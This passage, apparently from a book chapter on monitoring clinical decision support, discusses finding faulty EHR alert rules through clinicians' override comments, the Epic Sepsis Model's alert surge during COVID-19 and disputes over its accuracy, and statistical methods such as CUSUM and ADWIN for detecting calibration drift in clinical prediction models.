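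Monitoring alerts may produce only a modest number of signals to investigate. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) reviewed five years of data on 226 alert rules, using both control charts and expert inspection of graphs. They found 21 candidate anomalies in 8,300 alert-months, or about four a year.

An alert's firing rate can change even when its rule is not broken. The Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which break into a user's work, for the first half of 2023. Among those that staff overrode (dismissed without doing what the alert advised), one rose sharply in April, mostly at a single site. It warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al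 Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it. The explanation came from interviews. The clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. At that site, many of the nurses were new, the infections were more complex than elsewhere, and the nurses felt that checking isolation was the infection-control team's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to that team.

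The hospital's practice had drifted, so a rule that hadn't changed became much more of a nuisance at one site. The count showed when and where this happened, but only the staff could explain why.

The Mayo data also include eight alerts that would not stand out on a chart of changes because they were not getting worse. Staff overrode them about 95% of the time throughout the six months, and they accounted for 40% of all overrides. Some had a design fault, while others existed to satisfy a regulation.

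### What staff typed into the override box

When staff override an alert, they can often type a reason. Hospitals keep these comments for audit, but often nobody reads them. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, which includes Brigham and Women's, noticed that some sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether such comments could reveal malfunctioning alert rules (*Cranky comments*, 2019).

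Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules showed users at least one alert. The study examined the 120 rules with ten or more comments, which had 36,369 comments in total. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and checked them against the patient's record and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once against its stated logic, and as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the record. The study found 62 rules broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound.

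One broken rule recommended beta blockers for patients with heart disease. The comments on it included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". These patients were taking carvedilol, but the drug database classed it as an alpha/beta blocker, and the rule left out that class. Another rule warned of low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for instance because the blood sample had spoiled. After the hospital corrected the rule, the weekly number of alerts fell from 977 to 474.

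The 75 faulty rules are more than a quarter of the 282. The true share could be higher, since nobody examined the 162 rules with few or no comments. But a single misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so the total is a poor measure of how much trouble each one caused.

### Why the wording of comments mattered more than their number

Reading tens of thousands of comments is slow, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways to put the faulty rules at the top of a list.

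The first was the number of comments divided by the number of alerts, on the theory that staff comment more often on bad alerts. For the second, they compiled a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance or a fault, and calculated the share of each rule's comments that contained any of them. The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from labelled examples. A reviewer marked ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. The program then weighs each word, or pair of neighbouring words, by how much more often it occurs in the first group:

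weight = ln(P(word | worth investigating) / P(word | not worth investigating))

The naive Bayes program adds up the weights of the words in a comment, much as Wald's test adds up the scores of successive patients, and allows for how common each kind of comment is. It is called naive because it treats the words as independent. The ranking used the share of each rule's comments that the program flagged.

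| Ranking | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments matching the word list | 0.723 | 16 |
| Share of comments flagged by naive Bayes | 0.738 | 17 |

The AUC here is the chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one. Because 75 of the 120 rules were faulty, a random order would have put 12 or 13 of them in the top 20, and ranking by comment frequency put fewer there.

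One reason is that people use the comment box for many purposes. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, classified 200 pieces of feedback, half of them override comments. In 22%, the user gave a clinical reason for an exception, such as a patient about to go home, and in another 10% the user accepted the alert or supplied the requested information. Only 19% said that the alert was firing inappropriately. A sound rule that calls for an explanation can therefore attract a comment nearly every time. A fault can even lower the ratio of comments to alerts if it produces thousands of extra alerts that most people dismiss without commenting. The wording of the comments is more informative than the ratio because it can show that the alert doesn't match the patient.

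The organisation dropped the classifier because its small advantage over the word list did not justify the labelling work. Staff there now read every comment from the previous day in an email that highlights those expressing annoyance.

The results come from a single organisation. The study used the comments both to rank the rules and to decide which were faulty, so the rankings partly predict which rules a reader of comments would investigate. It did not look at changes over time, so it shows that comments can identify a faulty rule, but not how soon after the fault appears.

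Unlike firing rates, comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day. Such a rule fires at a steady rate, so nothing on a chart looks unusual, just as a chart comparing Bristol's surgeons with their own past might never have signalled a problem. A doctor compares the alert with the patient and can say that it is wrong however old the fault is. But the comment box appears only with an alert, so no comment could have revealed the missing amiodarone or lead reminders. Aaron and colleagues recommend combining several methods, and their organisation also monitors firing rates, changes to rules and changes to the underlying codes.

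### Staff comments in routine use

Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners HealthCare) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center both check staff comments every working day. Each alert also has smiling, neutral and frowning faces that open a feedback form. Between January 2019 and June 2022, the two organisations collected 623,270 override comments and 2,639 comments through the faces. Staff left an override comment on only 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt, so most alerts, good or bad, received no comment.

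Rubins and colleagues describe an alert about certain antidepressants and anaesthesia that went live by mistake while set to appear for every adult. An analyst had temporarily chosen that setting to make it easier to take a screenshot. Complaints arrived through the faces within minutes of the clinics opening, and the same complaint came through the IT help desk much later. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

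A gradual or local fault may produce only one or two remarks. In one case, a single comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led the team to another list of beta blockers that omitted carvedilol. After they added it, that alert fired 97% less often. In another case, a user at a small community hospital complained about an alert asking doctors to assign each patient to a primary team. The hospital was too small to have such teams, so the alert appeared for every patient there. The alert may have been useful at the larger hospitals, and the network's overall count would not have shown that it was useless at the small one.

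The carvedilol error had already turned up in the earlier study, and such repeats are common. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems. A complaint at one hospital is therefore a good reason to check the same rule at others, even if nobody there has complained.

The daily review at Mass General Brigham takes about an hour, plus up to half an hour for looking into patients' records. It depends on a central team that knows the rules well, which smaller organisations may not have. The feedback faces did not yet cover predictive models, so this experience, though encouraging, concerns only simple rules.

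A sudden change in the number of responses can still be useful. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, by Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, describes a health system that put feedback links in about 400 alerts in October 2024 and received 1,956 responses by the following March. Of these, 43% had no numerical rating, which made them harder to analyse, but a spike in unrated responses exposed a faulty new alert soon after its launch. This is consistent with the Boston result, because some alerts always attract more comments than others, so a high number means little, whereas a jump for one alert is a change from its own usual level.

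### Overrides without comments

Most overrides come without a comment, and some researchers want to learn from those too. *Learning from Disagreement (2026)* argues that each override is a labelled preference, because an expert chose a different action from the system's recommendation for a particular patient. Developers already train language models on human preferences of this form.

Override rates are hard to interpret because staff override alerts for many reasons. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of the 742, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Most of these doctors were putting off a decision, but a system trained only on their clicks could treat the overrides as disagreement with the treatment. Repeated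 false alerts can also make overriding a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out, and staff then dismiss correct alerts too. A change in the override rate is a reason to check a rule, but finding out what is wrong requires a comment from staff or a conversation with them.

### Language models that read the comments

Vanderbilt's staff typed 85,886 override comments in the year to September 2023. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could summarise such comments. The study used eight alerts with 3,919 comments, and two doctors and the model each wrote a summary for every alert. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The model's summaries scored higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for accuracy (4.5 for both).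 The experts found no invented content.

GPT-4 is an old model now, and current ones would probably do better. The more serious limitation is that nobody tested whether the summaries helped people find more broken rules. The experts only judged whether the summaries were good.

*An LLM pipeline to elevate the clinician voice* applies the idea to feedback on an AI tool that summarises patients' charts. In a pilot from July to September 2025, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries and left written comments on 124. A language model running on the hospital's own computers split the comments into 331 points and labelled each by topic and as positive or negative. The general verdict on the tool was mostly favourable, but 21 of the 26 labels about its handling of laboratory results were negative, as were all six about dates. An overall satisfaction score would have hidden both problems. The pilot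 shows that a model can identify which parts of a tool draw complaints, but at two months it was too short to show that a model can detect slow change.

Detecting a broken alert may require a different kind of summary. In the Vanderbilt study, GPT-4 was instructed to find the key reasons for not accepting an alert, which favours reasons that many people give. The carvedilol error and the useless alert at the small community hospital each came to light through a single remark, so a summary of the most common complaints could easily leave out both.

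## The Epic Sepsis Model in 2020: nurses noticed before the data were examined

Complaints about the Epic Sepsis Model are harder to interpret than complaints about a simple alert rule. A simple rule either matches a patient's record or it doesn't, so one comment can be enough to prove it broken. The Epic model estimates a risk, so an alert may have been reasonable even if the patient never developed sepsis. In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained that the model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off. Researchers later counted the alerts there and at other hospitals.

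### From score to alert

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, and the model is part of that software. The first version is a logistic regression, which has this general form:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item from the patient's record, and each b is a fixed weight. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki that there are about 50 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and past hospital visits (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*). Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

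The software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, a patient who just reached Michigan's threshold would have a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time.

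Each hospital decides how alerts reach its staff. *Alert to Action* describes how the Ochsner hospitals in Louisiana sort patients into four levels of risk. Alerts interrupt the care team only for the top two levels, and staff also see a checklist with a timer in the patient's record. At Michigan, nurses receive phone notices about sepsis in children, but these come from a separate alert.

An alert prompts a nurse to reassess the patient, and it can recur if the score stays high. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The warning appeared two or three times a day. In a podcast interview quoted in MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Habib said he thought the repeated warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether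 they were failing the patient.

### The pause at Michigan and the count at 24 hospitals

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Singh says nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". Their reports were also the main reason for a later study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which examined scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri.

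The researchers aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so their figures are not exactly what staff saw. Three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 inpatients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%, a drop due mainly to hospitals cancelling planned operations.

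The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones, so the average does not reliably show what happened at any one hospital. The pause at Michigan coincided with a rise in alerts, which supports the nurses' account. Wong and colleagues give no date for the first complaint.

### A CUSUM on the weekly figures

The published weekly figures are enough to test whether a CUSUM, the running total used for surgical deaths, would have caught the rise. A simple version adds up how far each week's share of patients with alerts exceeds a baseline:

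new total = max(0, old total + share − baseline − slack)

The baseline is 9%, the average for the eight weeks before the first case. The chart leaves one percentage point of slack out of the total each week so that small fluctuations do not build up. The chart signals when the total passes three points.

| Week beginning (days since first case) | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share with alerts | Chart total |
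|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% | 0 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 0 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 0.6 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 5.8 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 16.3 |

The week beginning on day 7 adds 0.6 and the week beginning on day 14 adds 5.2, so the chart signals in the third week, counting the week of the first case as week one. That third week ended at most two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. The chart might have given the hospital a little more time, but it might not have signaled before the nurses complained, since they did so before the pause.

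Counting alerts would have revealed the change more slowly. In the second week there were 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the earlier average of 921, because the hospitals were emptying. In the third week the count was 13% above its earlier average, while the share of patients with alerts was 68% above its earlier average. A CUSUM on the raw count, with the slack and threshold scaled to match, would have signalled in the fourth week. Hospitals that monitor how often simple rules fire, as in Boston, face the same problem whenever the number of patients changes.

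These settings were easy to choose after seeing the whole table. A different rule, which signals when a week's value is more than three standard deviations above the earlier average, would have signalled in the second week. Most sensible settings would have detected the rise by the fourth week because it was so large, but nobody knew in advance that it would be.

The chart also relies on pooled data that nobody had at the time. A hospital with 50 inpatients has only 350 patient-days a week. If every patient-day were independent, chance alone would give its weekly share a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the same settings would produce a false alarm roughly every 60 weeks. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because a patient who triggers an alert on Monday is likely to trigger another on Tuesday. A hospital of average size for this group, with about 420 inpatients,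 would have far fewer false alarms.

### Sicker patients, a less accurate model, or less time

The complaints may have arisen because patients were sicker, the model had become less accurate, or the nurses had less time to respond to each alert.

There is strong evidence that patients were sicker. Hospitals had sent home or turned away people awaiting planned operations, who rarely trigger sepsis alerts. If none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14.4%. The drop in patient numbers therefore explains at most five of the eleven percentage points by which the share rose. The rest reflects about 410 additional alerts a day, which cancelled operations cannot produce. COVID-19 patients are the obvious source, since more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died.

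Wong and colleagues did not compare the scores with outcomes, so it is unknown whether the model also became less accurate. Singh mentions a loss of accuracy as a possible cause, and later papers sometimes treat it as established. For instance, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode as an example of deterioration, but a count of alerts is not enough to show that. A loss of accuracy is still plausible. If doctors ordered more tests and drugs for suspected COVID-19, those orders could have raised the scores of patients who did not have sepsis.

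Each nurse probably had less time, with sicker patients and more alerts to handle, but the study measured neither staffing nor workload. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, because most hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. Wong and colleagues point out that this response may not suit patients with a virus.

The count therefore confirms that the nurses were right about the number of alerts, and it indicates that sicker patients were a large part of the reason. It cannot show that the model had decayed. The hospital could still justify a pause without knowing whether it had, because staff gain little from alerts they can't respond to, even correct ones. The risk was that some patients with sepsis would lose a useful warning.

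Other hospitals may have had no surge in alerts. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later records that included the pandemic. They found no surge and no significant change in AUC, although the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted. Training each model on its own hospital's patients may have helped. The study also compared whole years, and a yearly average can hide a short surge. For example, six weeks at 21% and 46 weeks at 9% average 10.4%.

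### How accurate the model was before the pandemic

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a validation of the model based on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. (The 9% in the pandemic study is lower because it covers a single day instead of a whole stay.) According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight patients with alerts to find one case.

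Most alerts were therefore false well before COVID-19. The pause came after the number of alerts changed, but a chart of alert counts would have been flat in 2019 if the model was equally poor throughout the year.

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration". In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that nurses and senior doctors need a higher one. It said every hospital has to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients clinicians might otherwise have missed.

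The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, although Michigan itself used a threshold of 6 for inpatients. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases and would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but there was only one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and less useful to hospitals and patients.

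In a later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected the model was picking up signs of what doctors already thought. A model that depends on doctors' orders can drift whenever doctors change their habits.

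There is also evidence in the model's favour. In a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, staff saw the sepsis warning for a randomly chosen group of emergency patients. These patients received antibiotics almost an hour sooner than the others, according to Epic's director of nursing informatics. The trial combined the model with a new way of working for doctors and pharmacists, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone.

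### Differences between hospitals and the revised model

The model's accuracy also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. If the same is true within one hospital over time, an influx of sicker patients could both increase the number of alerts and reduce the model's accuracy. But the study compared hospitals with each other, so it cannot confirm this.

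Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They set each system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

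| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four sites. The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only predictions from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. It is clearly better but still produces many false alerts, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours. The alert threshold ranges from 14 to 37 across the sites, so a score of 20 leads to an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. Hospitals that monitor this model together would need a separate baseline for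 each site.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation* recommends silencing repeat alerts for a period to reduce the burden. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction at the time it was made, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The second AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours. They suggest that an early false alert can silence a later one that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Local training might have improved all these results.

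According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### If the rise had been slow

In 2020, the share of patients with alerts more than doubled in three weeks, and staff could compare each shift with shifts from the previous month. The case is good evidence that nurses notice a sudden increase, but weak evidence that they would notice a gradual one.

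If the same rise, from 9% to 21%, had taken a year, the chart above would have signalled in the ninth week, ignoring chance variation, when the share was about 11%. By then, a nurse with five patients would have seen about one extra alert every ten days, so the chart would probably have detected the change well before the staff did. A total rise of less than one point would have stayed within the chart's slack, and the chart would have remained at zero.

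The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends that hospitals give frontline staff a way to flag suspected shifts to a committee that oversees AI. Its checklist for clinicians includes new equipment, new record templates and unexpected events such as a new disease, which staff are well placed to see. It also includes models that begin to overestimate or underestimate risk, which is much harder to judge at the bedside. If the share of correct alerts fell from 12% to 9%, a nurse who saw 100 alerts a year would find nine true cases instead of twelve, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chart of alert rates would not show the decline either if the number of alerts stayed the same.

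To detect that kind of decay, a hospital has to compare the scores with labels. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this for the model's second version in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model ran at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals for 24 weeks in 2024 with its scores hidden from staff. They calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift. But with about 240 sepsis cases a week, chance alone moves the weekly AUC by roughly 0.014 (one standard deviation). A steady loss of 0.02 a year would take about a year to stand out from that variation, and about two years at a single hospital with a ninth of the cases.

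## Kidney-injury models in US veterans' hospitals: accuracy lost over years

Dutta and colleagues looked for drift in the Epic model by recalculating its AUC every week, but a model can lose calibration while its AUC stays steady. The clearest demonstration of this comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions. Each predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. Some were regression models, and others were machine-learning models such as random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks. The researchers then tested the unchanged models on each of the next nine years of admissions. They used only past records, so no hospital staff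 saw the predictions or could have complained about them.

All seven models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with an AUC of roughly 0.75 throughout (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). But every model overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The share of admissions with the condition fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter in the final year. The actual overestimate could have been larger, because older and sicker patients usually get higher predictions.

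Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked this growth to the falling rate of kidney injury. They linked the differences between models to changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with kidney injury. The study covers one outcome in one hospital network, so it is weak evidence that machine-learning models generally stay better calibrated over time than regression models.

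### How a steady AUC can mislead

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows how large the problem can become. Van Calster and colleagues describe a retrospective check of the model on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

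A surgical team with an average mix of patients and a 5% death rate in the final year would have looked good on a risk-adjusted chart based on EuroSCORE. Its death rate would have been a third below the EuroSCORE prediction, but nearly twice the national rate. The error could also mislead a doctor deciding whether to operate. If EuroSCORE overestimated every patient's risk by the same proportion, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of less than 4%.

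Comparing the average prediction with the average outcome would have revealed the problem with EuroSCORE, but Davis and colleagues warn in their 2022 commentary that the ratio of observed to expected cases can hide drift among the patients for whom the prediction matters most. If a model predicts too much risk for healthy patients and too little for very sick ones, its average prediction can still match the average outcome.

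Discrimination does sometimes fall. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 2008–2010 and tested them on later years, again using only past records. By 2017–2019, the AUC for sepsis had fallen by 0.090. They estimate that among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case than it did originally. Training methods meant to make models resistant to drift did no better than ordinary training.

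### A calibration curve that changes with each patient

Members of the group that studied the veterans' hospitals later built a detector for this kind of decline and described it in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*. Their institution, Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), says that recalibrating models on a fixed schedule is inefficient and sometimes harmful. The detector is meant to show when a model needs updating.

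It starts with a calibration curve, which converts a predicted risk into the rate observed among patients with that prediction. In its simplest form the curve is:

ln(c / (1 − c)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's prediction and c is the corrected risk. If a = 0 and b = 1, c equals p and the model is perfectly calibrated. Extra terms allow the curve to bend.

Each time a patient's outcome becomes known, the program adjusts the curve slightly, a technique called online stochastic gradient descent:

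new a = a + η × (y − c)

new b = b + η × (y − c) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The outcome y is 1 if the patient had a kidney injury and 0 if not, and η is a small step size. Suppose the model and the curve both give a patient a risk of 20%, and the patient has no injury. With η = 0.01, a falls by 0.002. One patient barely moves the curve, but several hundred with fewer injuries than predicted will lower it. A larger step makes the curve respond sooner to real changes, but also more to noise.

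The program then records the patient's calibration error, which is the distance between p and c, and passes it to an algorithm called ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and lengthens it with each new patient. It also keeps dividing the window into an older and a newer part, trying many dividing points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance should allow, it signals and discards the older part. The version usually put into software requires a gap of at least:

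√(2σ²L / m) + 2L / (3m)

where L = ln(2 ln n / δ) and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The older part has n₀ patients, the newer part n₁, and the whole window n. σ is the spread of the errors, and δ sets how readily the algorithm gives false alarms. The table shows the gap needed when the older part has 5,000 patients, σ is two percentage points and δ is 5%.

| Patients in the newer part | Rise in average error needed for a signal |
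|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points |
| 300 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 3,000 | 0.4 points |

ADWIN can therefore detect a large change quickly, but a small one has to last longer before it is detected. Because the window keeps growing while nothing changes, ADWIN can compare the newest errors with errors from years earlier. This makes it better suited to detecting slow drift than a comparison with the previous three months.

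The detector would be slower than the table suggests. By the formula, it needs only about 370 new patients to detect a 1.5-point rise in error, the size of the fall in kidney injury at the veterans' hospitals. But 370 patients would include about 28 injuries at the old rate and 23 at the new one, and chance alone moves that count by about five. The curve would need more patients to reflect the change. The formula also wrongly assumes that the curve's errors are independent, when each one comes from a curve that has hardly moved since the last patient. A hospital would have to check the false alarm rate by simulation.

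The Vanderbilt researchers report that the detector accurately identified drift in both simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the window of data that the detector kept after signaling drift came mostly from patients seen after the change, so a hospital can use it to update the model. In 2022, Davis and colleagues said that Vanderbilt planned to retrain its live suicide-risk model and then maintain it with surveillance tailored to that model.

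### CUSUM charts for calibration

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend the CUSUM that Steiner and colleagues developed for surgery. They use the same simple curve as above, but the designer chooses a and b in advance to describe the kind of miscalibration to look for. If g is the risk that this curve gives for a prediction p, the scores are:

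outcome occurs: ln(g / p)

outcome does not occur: ln((1 − g) / (1 − p))

With b = 1 and a = ln 2, this is the surgical chart's test for doubled odds. Other values of b test whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. The chart's threshold changes during monitoring.

Suppose one veterans' hospital with 5,000 admissions a year, all at average risk, had used such a chart to test for a fall in the rate from 7.7% to 6.2%, with one false alarm every 20 years. By a rough calculation, the chart would have taken about 2,500 patients, or six months, to signal if the whole fall had happened at once. If the rate had fallen evenly over nine years, the chart would typically have taken four or five years. Pooling 20 such hospitals, with the same number of false alarms per year, would have cut that delay to between two and three years.

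The two methods also have different baselines. The Vanderbilt detector detects increases in error, so it may never signal for a model that has been equally inaccurate since its first day. The CUSUM compares outcomes with predictions and would eventually signal for that model if it was designed to detect that kind of error. A CUSUM that tests for overprediction, for instance, can miss a model that starts to underpredict. ADWIN responds to growing error in either direction, but it has discarded the data from the better years by the time it signals. If the hospital ignores the signal, ADWIN will use the worse performance as its new baseline.

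The Vanderbilt method appears to work for models other than logistic regression, although Franck and colleagues write that it does not. Its calibration curve is a form of logistic regression, but the curve needs only outcomes and predictions, and any risk model can supply the predictions. *Detection of calibration drift* also describes the method as suitable for many learning algorithms. Franck and colleagues demonstrated their own chart on simulated data and on a program that distinguishes pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals, so the chart still needs a clinical test.

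*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes inserted. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best, ahead of ADWIN and CUSUM. The scoring is of limited use for slow decline in a hospital model's accuracy, because a detector got credit for signalling at any point during a gradual change or for a set period afterwards. A detector that signalled only after a nine-year decline was complete could count as successful.

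### The cancer model at the University of Pennsylvania

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to estimate which cancer patients are likely to die within six months, so that doctors can talk to them early about the care they want. Unlike the veterans' models, it was in live use when its performance changed. Ravi Parikh and colleagues reported in 2022 that its sensitivity, the share of patients who died that it had flagged as high-risk, fell by about seven percentage points during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed low. Parikh later told KFF Health News that the tool had failed to prompt a conversation hundreds of times.

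The suspected cause is that patients had fewer laboratory tests while they were avoiding hospitals. The model relies on test results, so a very sick patient with no recent results can look healthier than they are. The AUC and calibration did not decline much. Sensitivity can still drop because it depends on how many patients are on each side of a fixed threshold. If missing results move a patient from just above the threshold to just below it, the doctor gets no prompt, even though the patient's rank has hardly changed.

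The researchers discovered the decline by going back over past predictions and deaths. A doctor could hardly have noticed it, for the same reason that nobody noticed the missing amiodarone reminders in Boston. Labels also took six months to arrive. A chart of the number of laboratory tests per patient could have shown a change within weeks, though not whether it had harmed the predictions. (Researchers in Toronto and Scotland have tested ways to monitor models before outcomes are known.)

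### Recalibration or retraining

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its output, while retraining, or refitting, estimates the model's weights again from newer data. The simplest recalibration changes only the calibration curve's intercept, a, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk together. The next simplest also changes the slope, b.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) compares these options for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will survive for 28 days. It uses past records of 34,912 patients at 12 Northwell Health hospitals in New York. Between the early test group and later patients, the AUC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, but the average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 0.047 to 0.119. Survival had improved from 77% to 89%. The researchers checked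 calibration after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000, and updated the model whenever the gap exceeded 0.03. Changing a alone reduced the average gap to 0.021, and changing both a and b reduced it to 0.016. Refitting the model did about as well, at 0.014.

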